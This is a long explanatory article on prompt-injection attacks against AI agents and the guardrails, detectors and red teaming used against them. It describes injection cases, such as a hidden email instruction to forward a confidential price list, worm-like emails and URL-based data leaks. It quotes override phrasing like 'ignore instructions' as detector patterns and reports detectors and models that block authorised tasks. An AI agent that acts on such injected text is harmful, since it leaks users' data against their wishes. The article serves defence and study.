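# Guardrails against prompt injection: how real-time detection and content filtering work, where they fail, and how red teaming should shape them

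## Prompt injection, guardrails and red teaming

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model. The attacker writes text that the software will read, and the text leads the model to do what the attacker wants instead of what the developer or user asked for. The risk is greatest in agents because they can act on the wrong instruction, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. An agent is an AI system in which a language model calls tools (email, a browser, files) over several steps to carry out a user's task. Developers respond with guardrails, which are checks outside the model's training that inspect inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs and can intervene. They also attack their own systems to find out where the defences fail, a practice called red teaming.

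An assistant might be able to read its user's email, send mail and attach files. The user asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One message, apparently from a supplier, contains instructions for the assistant to forward the company's confidential price list to an outside address. The assistant should ignore the instructions or mention them in the summary as something odd. If the injection works, the assistant sends the price list, and the user gets a good summary and notices nothing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes almost the same case in its account of Claude Opus 4.5, except that the instructions are in white text that the human reader can't see.

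### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the body of every email all go into that one sequence. The supplier's paragraph is an instruction about a file and a recipient, much like those the user types, and the model has learned in training to carry out such instructions.

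In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task if the sentence to be translated contained an instruction to write something else. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), comparing the problem to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, the attacker types a fragment of database code into a field such as a username, a careless program pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database cannot mistake one for the other. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he admitted that he had no reliable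 way to stop prompt injection. In April 2023 he added a note to the original post saying that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

Model developers have since built what looks like the missing separation. They wrap text in role tags that mark it as system instructions, user message, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer or tool output (the text or image that a tool returns, such as an email body), and they train the model to treat tool output as information without authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well this separation holds inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the five tags and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the tags apart. Because the wording was the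 same under every tag, the probe could only learn how the tag itself affects the activations.

The researchers then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that the text was reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when all tags were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was relabelled as user text. The result therefore depended almost entirely on the style of the writing rather than the label. The same measurement also predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe showed the least confusion between roles to 70% where it showed the most.

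One gardening conversation is a small case, although the paper repeats the comparison on other models, and a correlation doesn't prove that role confusion explains every successful attack. Ye and colleagues also draw a distinction that is useful even if one doubts the probe. A model may ignore the supplier's paragraph because it identifies the paragraph as tool output, in which case the phrasing doesn't matter. Or it may ignore the paragraph because requests for confidential files resemble attacks from its training, in which case an unfamiliar kind of request can get through. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on this sort of memorised resistance.

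### Who attacks whom

In direct injection, the attacker types into the application itself to make it act against the developer's instructions. An early case was a recruitment company's Twitter bot that answered any post about remote work. Within days, strangers had made it reveal its instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker places the text in content that an agent reads, such as the supplier's email. The victim is usually the user, who has typed nothing wrong and may never see the text. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get past the model's safety rules and make it produce something its developer forbids, such as a recipe for napalm.

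In a March 2024 entry in *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, Willison (2025) gives a simple test: there is no prompt injection unless an application joins trusted text to untrusted text. The test also covers accidents, where there is no attacker. Someone loaded the documentation for Willison's own software into a question-answering chatbot and asked it for the meaning of life, and the chatbot replied as a witty gerbil. The release notes contained a usage example in which a person asks a model to play a witty gerbil. The search step had picked that passage as the best match for the question, and the model followed it.

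The term "prompt injection" has no settled definition. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection, as Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out. According to the OECD's summary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy covers direct and indirect injection and lists misuse separately. This matters to buyers of security products because a vendor may train a "prompt injection" detector on jailbreaks. Willison warns that such a product may block a request for napalm instructions but miss an email that asks the assistant to forward the latest sales figures.

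Until early 2023, most work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They built a test assistant on GPT-4 that could search, open web pages, read and send email, read an address book and keep notes. They gave it prepared content to avoid putting real systems at risk. In one demonstration, an incoming email acted as a worm by making the assistant look up the user's contacts and forward the email to them. In another, the assistant saved part of the injection in its notes. After a reset, the injection took effect again when the user asked the assistant to read those notes.

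They also tested Microsoft's commercial Bing Chat. It ended the session when a user typed known jailbreak text, but the model followed such text when it arrived inside a web page. The check's builders had put it on user input, where they expected attacks. The paper demonstrates attacks but reports no success rates, and one attack, on a code-completion tool, was much less effective in larger programs. It did show that an attacker needs no access to the system beyond the ability to put text where the system will read it. For an email assistant, anyone who knows the address can do this.

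### A flaw that may be permanent

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He argued that the comparison with SQL injection, which gave prompt injection its name, had become dangerous because it led security staff to expect a similar fix. Databases distinguish instructions from data, and parameterised queries enforce that distinction. Inside a language model, he wrote, there is "only ever 'next token'". Detecting injections, training models to rank instructions above data and marking the data for the model are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concluded that prompt injection may well never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

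His alternative is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. If designers can't eliminate the confusion, they should limit the damage it can do. David C passes on a rule of thumb that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those one would grant that party. A company wouldn't let a random correspondent send files from its account, so an assistant shouldn't be able to do so while reading that correspondent's email.

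By the summer of 2026 this was the prevailing view among security researchers, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*. The warning is only about guarantees, and only about models as they exist now. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes research that tries to change the models. In one method, ASIDE, the application decides which tokens count as data. A fixed rotation is then applied to the numerical representation of each of those tokens, which gives the model a structural mark that they are data. Red Hat calls it promising but not yet perfect.

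Models have become much harder to redirect, which is consistent with the warning. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison (2026) reported in June on a public challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval, who invited people to email his assistant and extract a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few written rules about email, and none of 6,000 attempts succeeded. This would put the true success rate below about 1 in 2,000 with 95% confidence only if the attempts were a random sample of the attacks the assistant would ever face. They were instead the ideas of about 2,000 volunteers, and a more skilled attacker could still succeed. Willison credits the laboratories' training for the result but would still not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

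### Injection detectors and content filters

An injection detector is a guardrail that checks whether a text contains instructions to the AI system that go against its user's request. A content filter checks whether a text contains forbidden content, such as harmful instructions, personal data or secrets. Either can examine the model's input, its output, or the action an agent is about to take. Even a good content filter doesn't make the detector unnecessary, as the email assistant example shows.

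The price list is an ordinary business document, and the paragraph that asks for it is polite and mentions nothing violent, obscene or illegal. A filter for harmful content can check the incoming message, the outgoing message and the attachment, and correctly find nothing harmful in any of them. A filter for secrets is more likely to flag the price list, especially if someone has stamped it "confidential". But the user also sends confidential documents to the company's accountant and lawyers, and the text of the price list doesn't show whether the user decided to send it this time.

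The supplier's request is a problem because of who made it. If the user had typed the same words, they would be a task the assistant should carry out. A detector therefore has to consider where a text came from and, ideally, what the user asked for. This is harder than looking for forbidden content, because legitimate email is full of instructions. Colleagues ask for files and shops ask customers to confirm an address, so a detector that flagged every request would make the assistant useless.

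Greshake and colleagues found that when an injected instruction led Bing Chat to give an answer that plainly broke the rules, a filter deleted the answer halfway through. Deleting the answer did not remove the injection, and the model kept following it in the next questions.

### What red teaming adds

In red teaming, people or programs attack their own organisation's system in a planned way to find its failures. A red team for the email assistant would write many messages that try to obtain the price list, vary the sender and the pretext, and record which ones succeeded. Teams usually do this at intervals, before a release or after the assistant gains a new tool. Even Anthropic's internal team, which by the company's account probes its browser agent continuously, can only try attacks that its members or their programs devise. A guardrail acts on every request, including those no red team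 foresaw, though it may not act correctly on them.

Anthropic uses both guardrails and red teaming. Classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters the model's context, while human researchers look for ways past the defences. The company finds that people consistently do better than automated systems at discovering creative attacks. Guardrails need red teaming because an injection that a detector misses looks the same in its log as a harmless message. To count the misses, someone has to send messages they know to be attacks.

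Suppose a red team sends the email assistant 100 injected messages mixed with 10,000 harmless ones. The detector scores each message from 0 to 1 and flags any above the threshold, and the system withholds flagged messages from the model. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Injected messages flagged (of 100) | Harmless messages flagged (of 10,000) | Injected messages that obtained the price list (of 100) |
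|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 200 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 20 | 12 |

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of injected items that the detector flags, here 90% at the lower threshold and 70% at the higher. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 2% and 0.2%. Raising the threshold means the detector flags 180 fewer harmless messages but misses 20 more attacks. Both rows describe the same detector, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

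The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, 4% and 12% in the table. It measures the whole system, including the model's ability to ignore injected messages that the detector misses. At the lower threshold, the detector misses ten injected messages and the model ignores six of them.

These are rates per attempt, and an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For 50 emails with *p* at 4%, that is 87%. Real attempts are not independent. Sending fifty copies of a message that has already failed may achieve nothing, while an attacker who revises each message after seeing the last response may need far fewer than fifty. Published rates differ in whether they cover a single attempt or repeated ones. Anthropic gives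 its test attacker 100 attempts in each environment but computes the rate over single attacks, and it regards even 1% on that measure as a meaningful risk.

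## Where the checks sit and what they do when they fire

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the conversation so far and either answers the user or proposes a tool call. If it proposes a call, the application carries it out, adds the tool output to the conversation and runs the model again. To summarise the morning's messages, the email assistant calls its mailbox tool, receives the messages and writes an answer. If the supplier's injection works, the assistant makes an extra tool call before answering, which sends the price list. A guardrail can inspect text at four points in this loop: the user's message, the tool output, the proposed tool call and the final answer.

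### Four places for a check

A check on the user's message covers only one harmless sentence, because the supplier's email is still in the mailbox. It can catch a jailbreak or an injection in a document the user pastes in, but not this attack. It is quick, though. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source guardrail system that Meta uses in production. The system's text classifier, Prompt Guard 2, takes 19 or 92 milliseconds, depending on the version, to process 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics processor.

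The injected paragraph first appears in the tool output, so only a check at this point can keep it from the model. The check receives the whole email, including white text that the user can't see. It often doesn't receive the user's request, and it can't determine whether the user has been expecting the supplier to ask for a price list. Flagging every instruction wouldn't solve this, because some instructions are part of an authorised task. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that asks for a code it has just sent to the inbox. It reports that models trained to resist injections sometimes stopped at such a step and left an authorised task unfinished. An overcautious detector would have the same effect.

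Delay matters more here, because a long task can involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), a paper on protecting browser agents, describes a detector that runs while the agent's model plans its next step. The detector takes less than a second, about as long as the planning, so it adds little delay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds when used as a detector on the same web pages. Running detection and planning in parallel is safe only if the agent waits for the detector's result before it acts.

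Once the assistant proposes to send the price list, a check can compare that action with the user's request. The user asked for a summary, so emailing a file to a stranger looks wrong, however politely the supplier asked for it. The comparison is much less useful if the user said "deal with this morning's messages", since that might include sending a supplier a file. It also can't catch an injection that only changes the summary, because that involves no suspicious tool call.

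Tools that don't obviously send data also need checks. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe an AI travel agent that leaks the user's chat history by fetching a web page whose address contains the stolen data. In a log they published, a language model took 0.9 seconds to judge one proposed action and 1.5 seconds to judge the next. Ordinary code can compare an address with a list of permitted ones in a tiny fraction of that time.

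A check on the final answer comes too late to protect the price list, because the file has already been sent and there is nothing wrong with the summary in the answer. The check can still stop a summary that contains a password or a link to a phishing site. But the system must either hold back the answer until the check has finished or delete text that the user has already begun to read, as Bing Chat's filter did.

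### Preparing the text

A check may not receive the same text as the agent. If an injection is only in the agent's copy, even a perfect detector will miss it. Email attachments, for example, usually travel in Base64, an encoding that represents a file as letters and digits. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, Google's screening service doesn't decode Base64, hexadecimal or URL encoding. The email assistant's developer therefore has to decode the message first and pass the decoded text to both the check and the agent.

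Invisible characters and stray spaces can break a suspicious word into pieces that a classifier doesn't recognise. Meta changed how Prompt Guard 2 splits text into tokens to make it more resistant to this. Another remedy is to delete such characters before the check, but this can damage legitimate text, since Persian and many emoji use invisible joining characters. Deletion can also remove evidence of an attack, since a supplier has little reason to hide text in an email. The program that cleans the message should therefore record what it removed.

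Web pages and formatted emails are harder to check because their source code contains text that an ordinary visitor doesn't see, such as comments, hidden form fields and text for screen readers. A check that reads only the displayed text will miss an injection in a comment, which matters if the agent reads the code. Checking the code, however, means handling a lot of harmless material that looks suspicious. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such distractions on more than 20 detector configurations. Average balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless pages that a detector passes, was 90.2% on pages without distractions and 81.2% on pages with three.

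A check that reads only the page's code misses text inside images and any text a script adds after the page loads. An agent that works from screenshots will read both, so the check should examine the page in whatever form the agent will use. If the agent doesn't need comments or hidden fields, the application can remove them from both the copy being checked and the copy the agent reads, though an agent that fills in forms may need some of those fields.

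Some tools return their own AI-written summary together with the original text. Zhang and colleagues discard the summary before the check and scan the original. The summary might omit the injection, or the injection might already have influenced the model that wrote it.

Long texts need to be split. Zhang and colleagues cut a long page into pieces that don't overlap, check all the pieces at once, and treat the whole page as malicious if the detector flags any of them. They acknowledge that this method can miss an injection that is recognisable only from two distant passages. A cut can also fall in the middle of an injection. Splitting also increases false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of harmless pages with 20 pieces of 512 tokens each. Zhang and colleagues tested accuracy on whole pages, so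 their published error rates don't include this effect.

Some services leave part of the text unchecked instead. Google Cloud lists a limit of 10,000 tokens for Model Armor's injection filter, and the service skips any file or text larger than 4 MB and scans only the first 256 links. A long but ordinary email thread can exceed 10,000 tokens if it quotes every earlier reply. Applications therefore need to distinguish "checked and found nothing" from "not checked", and splitting a long thread before submitting it is safer than relying on the important part to come first.

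### Responses to a flag

Suppose the check on the tool output flags the supplier's email. The simplest response is to drop the email before the model reads it. LlamaFirewall does this with web pages, and Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise* describes doing the same with documents that a user uploads. But if the email also said that Thursday's delivery would be late, the user misses that news. Worse, the summary looks complete, so the user has no reason to look for the missing email.

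A notice in place of the email at least makes the gap visible. Zhang and colleagues found that it helps the agent too, because an agent whose tool call simply fails may treat the failure as temporary and retry. Their notice states that the system blocked the content, so the agent can change course and tell the user. It deliberately omits the details, because an agent that tries to explain the attack might follow it, and an attacker who can see the agent's output could use the explanation to improve the next attempt.

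Leaving the email in place and warning the model about it preserves the delivery date, but it relies on the model that the attacker is trying to mislead. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise against relying on the model in this way in guidance reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They argue that an agent won't stop to reconsider after a warning as a person would. This is reasoning rather than a measured result, and a warning may well help some models, but it is a poor choice as the only protection for an action that nobody can undo.

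Asking the user brings in the one person who knows whether the price list should go out, but it works badly if the question comes too often. Suppose the assistant reads 200 harmless messages a day, the check wrongly flags 1% of them, and a real injection arrives once a year. The user will have dismissed about 700 false warnings before the real one, and will probably dismiss that too. Rittenhouse and Johnson suggest asking about actions instead of messages. A person approves high-impact actions whatever the confidence score, while low-impact actions with high confidence run unattended. The user can also answer "Send the price list to this outside address?", unlike "This message may contain an injection. Continue?"

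The most drastic response is to stop the task. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend automatically suspending an agent that crosses a set threshold, revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic and disabling its tools. This limits the damage after an agent has begun following an injection, when dropping the email would no longer help. It can also leave work half finished, with only three of four meetings moved. Anyone who can write a message that reliably triggers the check can stop the assistant from working, even if the assistant never follows the message's instructions.

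### When the check does not answer

When a check times out, crashes or becomes unreachable, the system has to either "fail open" (continue without the check) or "fail closed" (refuse to continue). Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a service that does both, depending on the fault. If Model Armor is unreachable or returns an error, the platform skips the screening and processes the request. If the request goes to a region where the developer's Model Armor settings don't exist, it fails. Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise* covers a separate product, in which the operator can choose what happens during an outage, including letting everything through.

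Failing open keeps the assistant available, but anyone who can overload the check can then get past it. Failing closed prevents this, but any fault in the check disrupts the assistant too. The choice can differ by action. During an outage, the email assistant could keep reading and summarising messages but hold all outgoing mail, including anything containing the price list, until the check is working again.

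### Cascades

A good check takes too long to run on everything, so a cascade runs a fast check on every item and sends only what it flags to a slower, better one. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) gives a time on the order of one second per check for detectors based on language models. At one second each, checking a million tool outputs would take about 278 hours of computing. If the first check flags 1% of them, the second needs about 2.8 hours to examine those 10,000.

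The saving lowers the detection rate, because the second check never receives the attacks that the first one misses. The overall rate is the first check's rate multiplied by the second's rate on the attacks that reach it, so improving the second check can't raise the total above the first's rate. Kale and Vishwanath built a first check from a probe and set its threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the applications it was trained on. On new tasks in those applications, it caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. If a second check caught 90% of those, the cascade would catch 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. In applications that were new to the first check, it caught 82%, and the same second check would reduce the total to about 74%.

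False alarm rates multiply in the same way, so a cascade also reduces false alarms. If the first stage flags 1% of harmless items and the second wrongly confirms one in twenty of those, users see 500 false alarms per million harmless items instead of 10,000. The first stage can therefore use a fairly low threshold, since each of its false alarms only takes a second of computing, as long as the system doesn't block anything until the second check agrees.

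CodeShield, a part of LlamaFirewall, checks agent-written code for security flaws in two stages. The first takes about 60 milliseconds and settles roughly 90% of cases in Meta's own use. The rest go to a deeper analysis that adds about 300 milliseconds. Most users never notice the second stage, but requests that reach it take several times as long as the others.

A cascade can also recover some of the first stage's misses. Zhang and colleagues propose sending borderline cases to a slower reasoning model, not just the items the first detector flags, so that an email scoring slightly below the threshold gets a second check. They suggest that security staff could also use these cases to see which new attacks their detector handles badly. They don't report how many more attacks the second check would catch.

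### LlamaFirewall as a worked example

LlamaFirewall has two checks for prompt injection. The first, Prompt Guard 2, scans user messages and tool outputs for the explicit wording of known jailbreak techniques, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Meta designed the previous version to detect attempts to change an agent's goal more generally, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. Meta therefore limited Prompt Guard 2 to explicit jailbreaks and uses the second check to detect broader attempts to change the agent's goal.

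That second check, AlignmentCheck, runs after the agent has chosen an action and before the application carries it out. It uses a separate language model to assess whether the action serves the user's request, based on that request, the agent's earlier steps, and the proposed action with the agent's reasoning. The standard prompt instructs this model to treat unclear cases as acceptable. If the model flags the agent as pursuing another goal, LlamaFirewall halts the task. In the email example, Prompt Guard 2 might well miss the supplier's polite paragraph, but AlignmentCheck would compare the user's request for a summary with the outgoing price list.

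An injection could also manipulate the judge. Chennabasappa and colleagues reduce this risk by withholding tool outputs from the judge and running Prompt Guard 2 over what it does receive. Some risk remains because an agent may repeat part of an injected message in its reasoning. That reasoning is still useful to the judge, since an agent may openly write that it is transferring money because of instructions on a website.

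They tested both checks on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in areas such as email and banking, with injections in the tool outputs. The figures below combine runs by ten models. The attack success rate is per attempt, and the last column gives the share of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack.

| Guardrail | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
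| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Together, the checks removed about nine-tenths of the successful attacks. The agents also completed about a tenth fewer tasks, and AlignmentCheck caused nearly all of that drop. Chennabasappa and colleagues call the drop modest. That may be fair for an assistant that handles a company's payments, but the drop would be hard to justify for one that summarises newsletters. Adding the scanner to AlignmentCheck removes about 40% of the remaining successful attacks and lowers the task completion rate by only another 0.4 percentage points.

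Both checks ran on every task, and a flag from either one counted, so this arrangement isn't a cascade. Prompt Guard 2 missed 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and AlignmentCheck alone left a success rate of 2.9%. If their misses had been independent, the combined success rate would have been about 1.2% (43% of 2.9%). The actual rate was somewhat higher, so some attacks escaped both checks for related reasons.

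These numbers are hard to apply to a live system. Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed recorded runs, all with the same type of static attack, and counted an attack as prevented if a check flagged the run at any point, so a flag after the price list had gone would count as a success. They may also have overstated the disruption to harmless tasks, because they counted every flagged one as lost, whereas a live agent might lose one web page and still finish.

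AlignmentCheck also needs a large model to work well. With Llama 4 Maverick, it detected over 83% of attacks on Meta's own test set and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. With the smallest models, it stopped many attacks in AgentDojo but made the agents far less useful. Meta describes it as experimental and recommends the full check for agents that handle sensitive data or critical actions.

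### Commercial services and developer libraries

Microsoft and Google sell checks as cloud services. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, offers all four placements from the email example, although the two on tool calls and tool responses are still in preview. Its injection detector, Prompt Shields, looks for jailbreaks in the user's input and for instructions hidden in documents, whether those documents are in the user's input or in a tool response. For a plain model, the developer can choose whether the service blocks flagged content or only reports it, but for an agent the service can only block it.

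An agent's own guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model. If a developer configures the agent to check only the user's message and the final answer, every incoming email goes unscanned. Someone who looked only at the model's settings could easily think the emails were being scanned.

Google's Model Armor screens prompts and responses, and can also screen traffic to and from agents through a component called Agent Gateway. It can block content or just log it, and Google advises customers to start with logging to find out how much legitimate traffic blocking would stop. It checks each prompt or response without the earlier conversation, so it can't detect that an outgoing price list has nothing to do with the summary the user requested. Coverage depends on how the customer connects it. The integration with Gemini Enterprise screens Google's assistant and agents that employees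 make in the app, but not custom agents the organisation built itself, so a company with its own email assistant would have to add screening another way.

Developers can write their own checks with a library such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which lets them write rules that intercept or change a model's inputs and outputs. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* describes a similar library that runs the developer's function on the user's prompt, on each tool call and its result, and on the final answer. The function can allow the content, block it, remove part of it or make the model try again, and it can hold a tool call until someone approves it. For the email assistant, a few lines of code could hold every message to an address outside the company for approval, whatever the model has read.

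## Text classifiers that look for injected instructions

A text classifier is a small model that reads a text and returns a single score for how much it looks like an attack. Prompt Guard 2 and most other downloadable injection detectors are text classifiers. They are easy to add because neither the agent nor its model has to change. Many tools combine them with a list of suspicious phrases.

### Word lists and pattern rules

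A pattern rule looks for a fixed phrase, or for a set of phrases described by a regular expression (a short formula for matching text). For example, a rule might match "ignore", "disregard" or "forget" when "instructions" follows within a few words.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the pattern rules of prompt-shield, the author's own open-source tool, on 8,276 attacks from three published collections that were not used to write the rules. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly tell a model to override its instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract data, but only 35% to 45% of the subtler indirect injections, which contain none of the usual override words.

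The high figures may overstate how well the rules work. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, counts 62 different attack instructions in InjecAgent, the collection that supplied 2,108 of the cases, so a rule that happened to match one instruction could catch dozens of cases. On a fourth collection, the same rules found almost nothing, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.033 out of 1.

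Munirathinam also tried to make the matching less literal with a method biologists use to compare gene sequences. It aligns a text with known attacks and gives partial credit for synonyms. The F1 score on that fourth collection rose to 0.378, but false alarms on a set of 339 harmless prompts containing suspicious words rose from 3 to 13.

Rules still do some jobs well. An operator can add one in minutes, and anyone can see why it fired. Chennabasappa and colleagues included a scanner for developers' own regular expressions in LlamaFirewall so that teams can respond quickly to new threats. Rules suit text with a fixed form, such as a phrase from a current attack or markers that imitate the application's own role tags. They work poorly on the supplier's email because an attacker can ask for a price list in hundreds of ways, and an English rule won't match any of them in Polish.

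### From text to score

A classifier replaces the list of phrases with a function learned from examples. When it receives the supplier's paragraph, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens and puts a special marker in front. An encoder, a language model built to process text rather than generate it, then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its layers repeatedly update each vector using the vectors before and after it, so "send" has a different vector in "send the price list" than in "send my regards". The marker's final vector, *h*, serves as a summary of the whole text.

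The final layer multiplies each number in *h* by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant: *z* = *w* · *h* + *b*. The logistic function converts this total into a score between 0 and 1:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A total *z* of 0 gives a score *s* of 0.5, a total of 2.2 gives 0.90, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. The detector flags the text if *s* is above the threshold. Many released models have two outputs, one for "harmless" and one for "attack", and *z* is the difference between them. The model card (documentation page) for NeuralTrust's *prompt-guard-oss-small* gives the threshold as a value of this difference. NeuralTrust chose it to flag 1% of harmless texts in its validation data, and warns that the rate may differ on other data.

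The weights come from training on texts that already have a label *y*, 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless text. For each text, a program calculates the cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −[*y* ln *s* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *s*)]

The loss is 0.11 for an attack with a score of 0.9 and 2.30 for an attack with a score of 0.1. The program then changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. Developers start from an encoder that has already learned general language, so this stage is short. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) trained the detector that became PIGuard by going through about 77,000 texts three times in batches of 32, which adjusted the weights roughly 7,200 times. The finished model takes about 15 milliseconds per text.

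A score of 0.9 means roughly a 90% chance of an attack only if attacks are as common in the mailbox as in the training data. About one in five of Li and Liu's training texts is an injection, a much higher share than in a normal mailbox, so the score would overstate the chance of an attack there.

Most of these encoders read at most 512 tokens at a time, so the application splits a longer email into windows, scores each one, and takes the highest score. Averaging the scores would hide the attack. If nineteen windows score 0.02 and one scores 0.98, the average is 0.07. Sheltron, a detector from 2026, uses overlapping windows so that a sentence cut off at the end of one window can appear whole in the next. Liu followed each model's documentation and found that most detectors cut off long inputs, so the developer has to split them.

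### Where the examples and labels come from

Li and Liu combined 20 public datasets. The sources of harmless text include Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests to a language model. The sources of injections include collections of known attacks and the output of programs that generate them. The final set had 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. Attacks inside spreadsheets and some other formats were rare, so Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 435 more examples in 17 formats, including emails, web pages and log files.

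Meta trains Prompt Guard on a similar mix of benign web text and user prompts, along with collections of attacks. It also adds injections of its own and attacks that its red team used on earlier versions of the detector.

Much of the labelling therefore depends on where a text came from, so nobody has to decide whether a given sentence would be an attack on a given user. Another method is to plant an attack in a clean document, which gives two versions with known labels. This can still produce wrong labels. When preparing test data, Liu first labelled a tool output as injected only if it contained the attack string word for word. The software had changed the line breaks in longer attacks, so Liu's check labelled every output with one kind of attack "harmless". Liu fixed this by running the same tool call with and without the attack and comparing the results.

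### Trigger words and NotInject

Training favors any feature that separates the attacks from the harmless texts, and single words do this fairly well. If "ignore" is common in the attacks and rare in the harmless texts, training can lower the loss by raising the score of any text that contains it. The few harmless texts with the word don't add enough loss to stop this.

Li and Liu give the example of a programmer who asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAI's second detector, then among the best open models, gave most of its attention to the word "ignore" and classified the question as an injection.

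To measure the problem, they built NotInject, the set of 339 harmless prompts on which Munirathinam tested the pattern rules. They ranked words by frequency in harmless texts and in attacks, and looked for words that ranked much higher in the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security experience removed words that had nothing to do with injection. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people checked the results.

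All four open detectors that Li and Liu tested classified fewer than 60% of these prompts as harmless. Li and Liu call this close to random guessing, but the comparison isn't quite right, because every prompt in the set is harmless and a detector that never flags anything would score 100%. A NotInject score should therefore be reported with a detection rate. Results broken down by number of trigger words are more informative. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite guard model wrongly flagged 2 of the prompts with one trigger word and 12 of those with three, as one would expect if the effects of suspicious words add up.

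Li and Liu's remedy starts with a trained detector. They feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so if the detector flags one, it must have learned to treat that token alone as a sign of injection. They then have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts around the flagged tokens, add these texts to the training data, and train a new detector from scratch. The share of NotInject prompts that passed rose from 64% to 87%, and the detection rate rose from 76% to 77%. Training the old detector further on the new texts raised the pass rate only to 68%, so the bias is evidently hard to remove once a model has learned it.

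One reason to discount the gain a little is that the new training texts come from the same model that wrote NotInject, with the same kind of prompt and the same pattern of one, two or three trigger words. The test therefore resembles the training data more than a real mailbox would. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the work under the detector's current name. Liu got identical scores from the InjecGuard and PIGuard downloads on every input, so there is no benefit in switching from one to the other.

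Removing the bias towards trigger words leaves other shortcuts in place. Liu gave PIGuard the output of a password tool, a two-word confirmation that the password had changed, and PIGuard gave it an injection score of 1.00. PIGuard also flagged 24.6% of harmless passages from software documentation, but only 5.6% after Liu stripped out the formatting code. Neither case involves the word "ignore". PIGuard had apparently learned to flag text that merely looked unusual.

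### ProtectAI and the first open detectors

The first open detectors appeared in 2023. Most build on DeBERTa, a Microsoft encoder that is free to use. ProtectAI, a security company, released one detector in 2023 and a second version in 2024, each with 184 million parameters (learned numbers). PIGuard is the same size and has the same 512-token limit, so its better results on NotInject must come from its training.

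These early models vary widely in quality. Liu left out two popular ones, from deepset and fmops, because they flagged every passage of software documentation. The fmops model also flagged two of five plain sentences like "The weather is nice today". According to Li and Liu, the makers didn't publish their training data or methods, so it's hard to tell what went wrong.

### Meta's two versions of Prompt Guard

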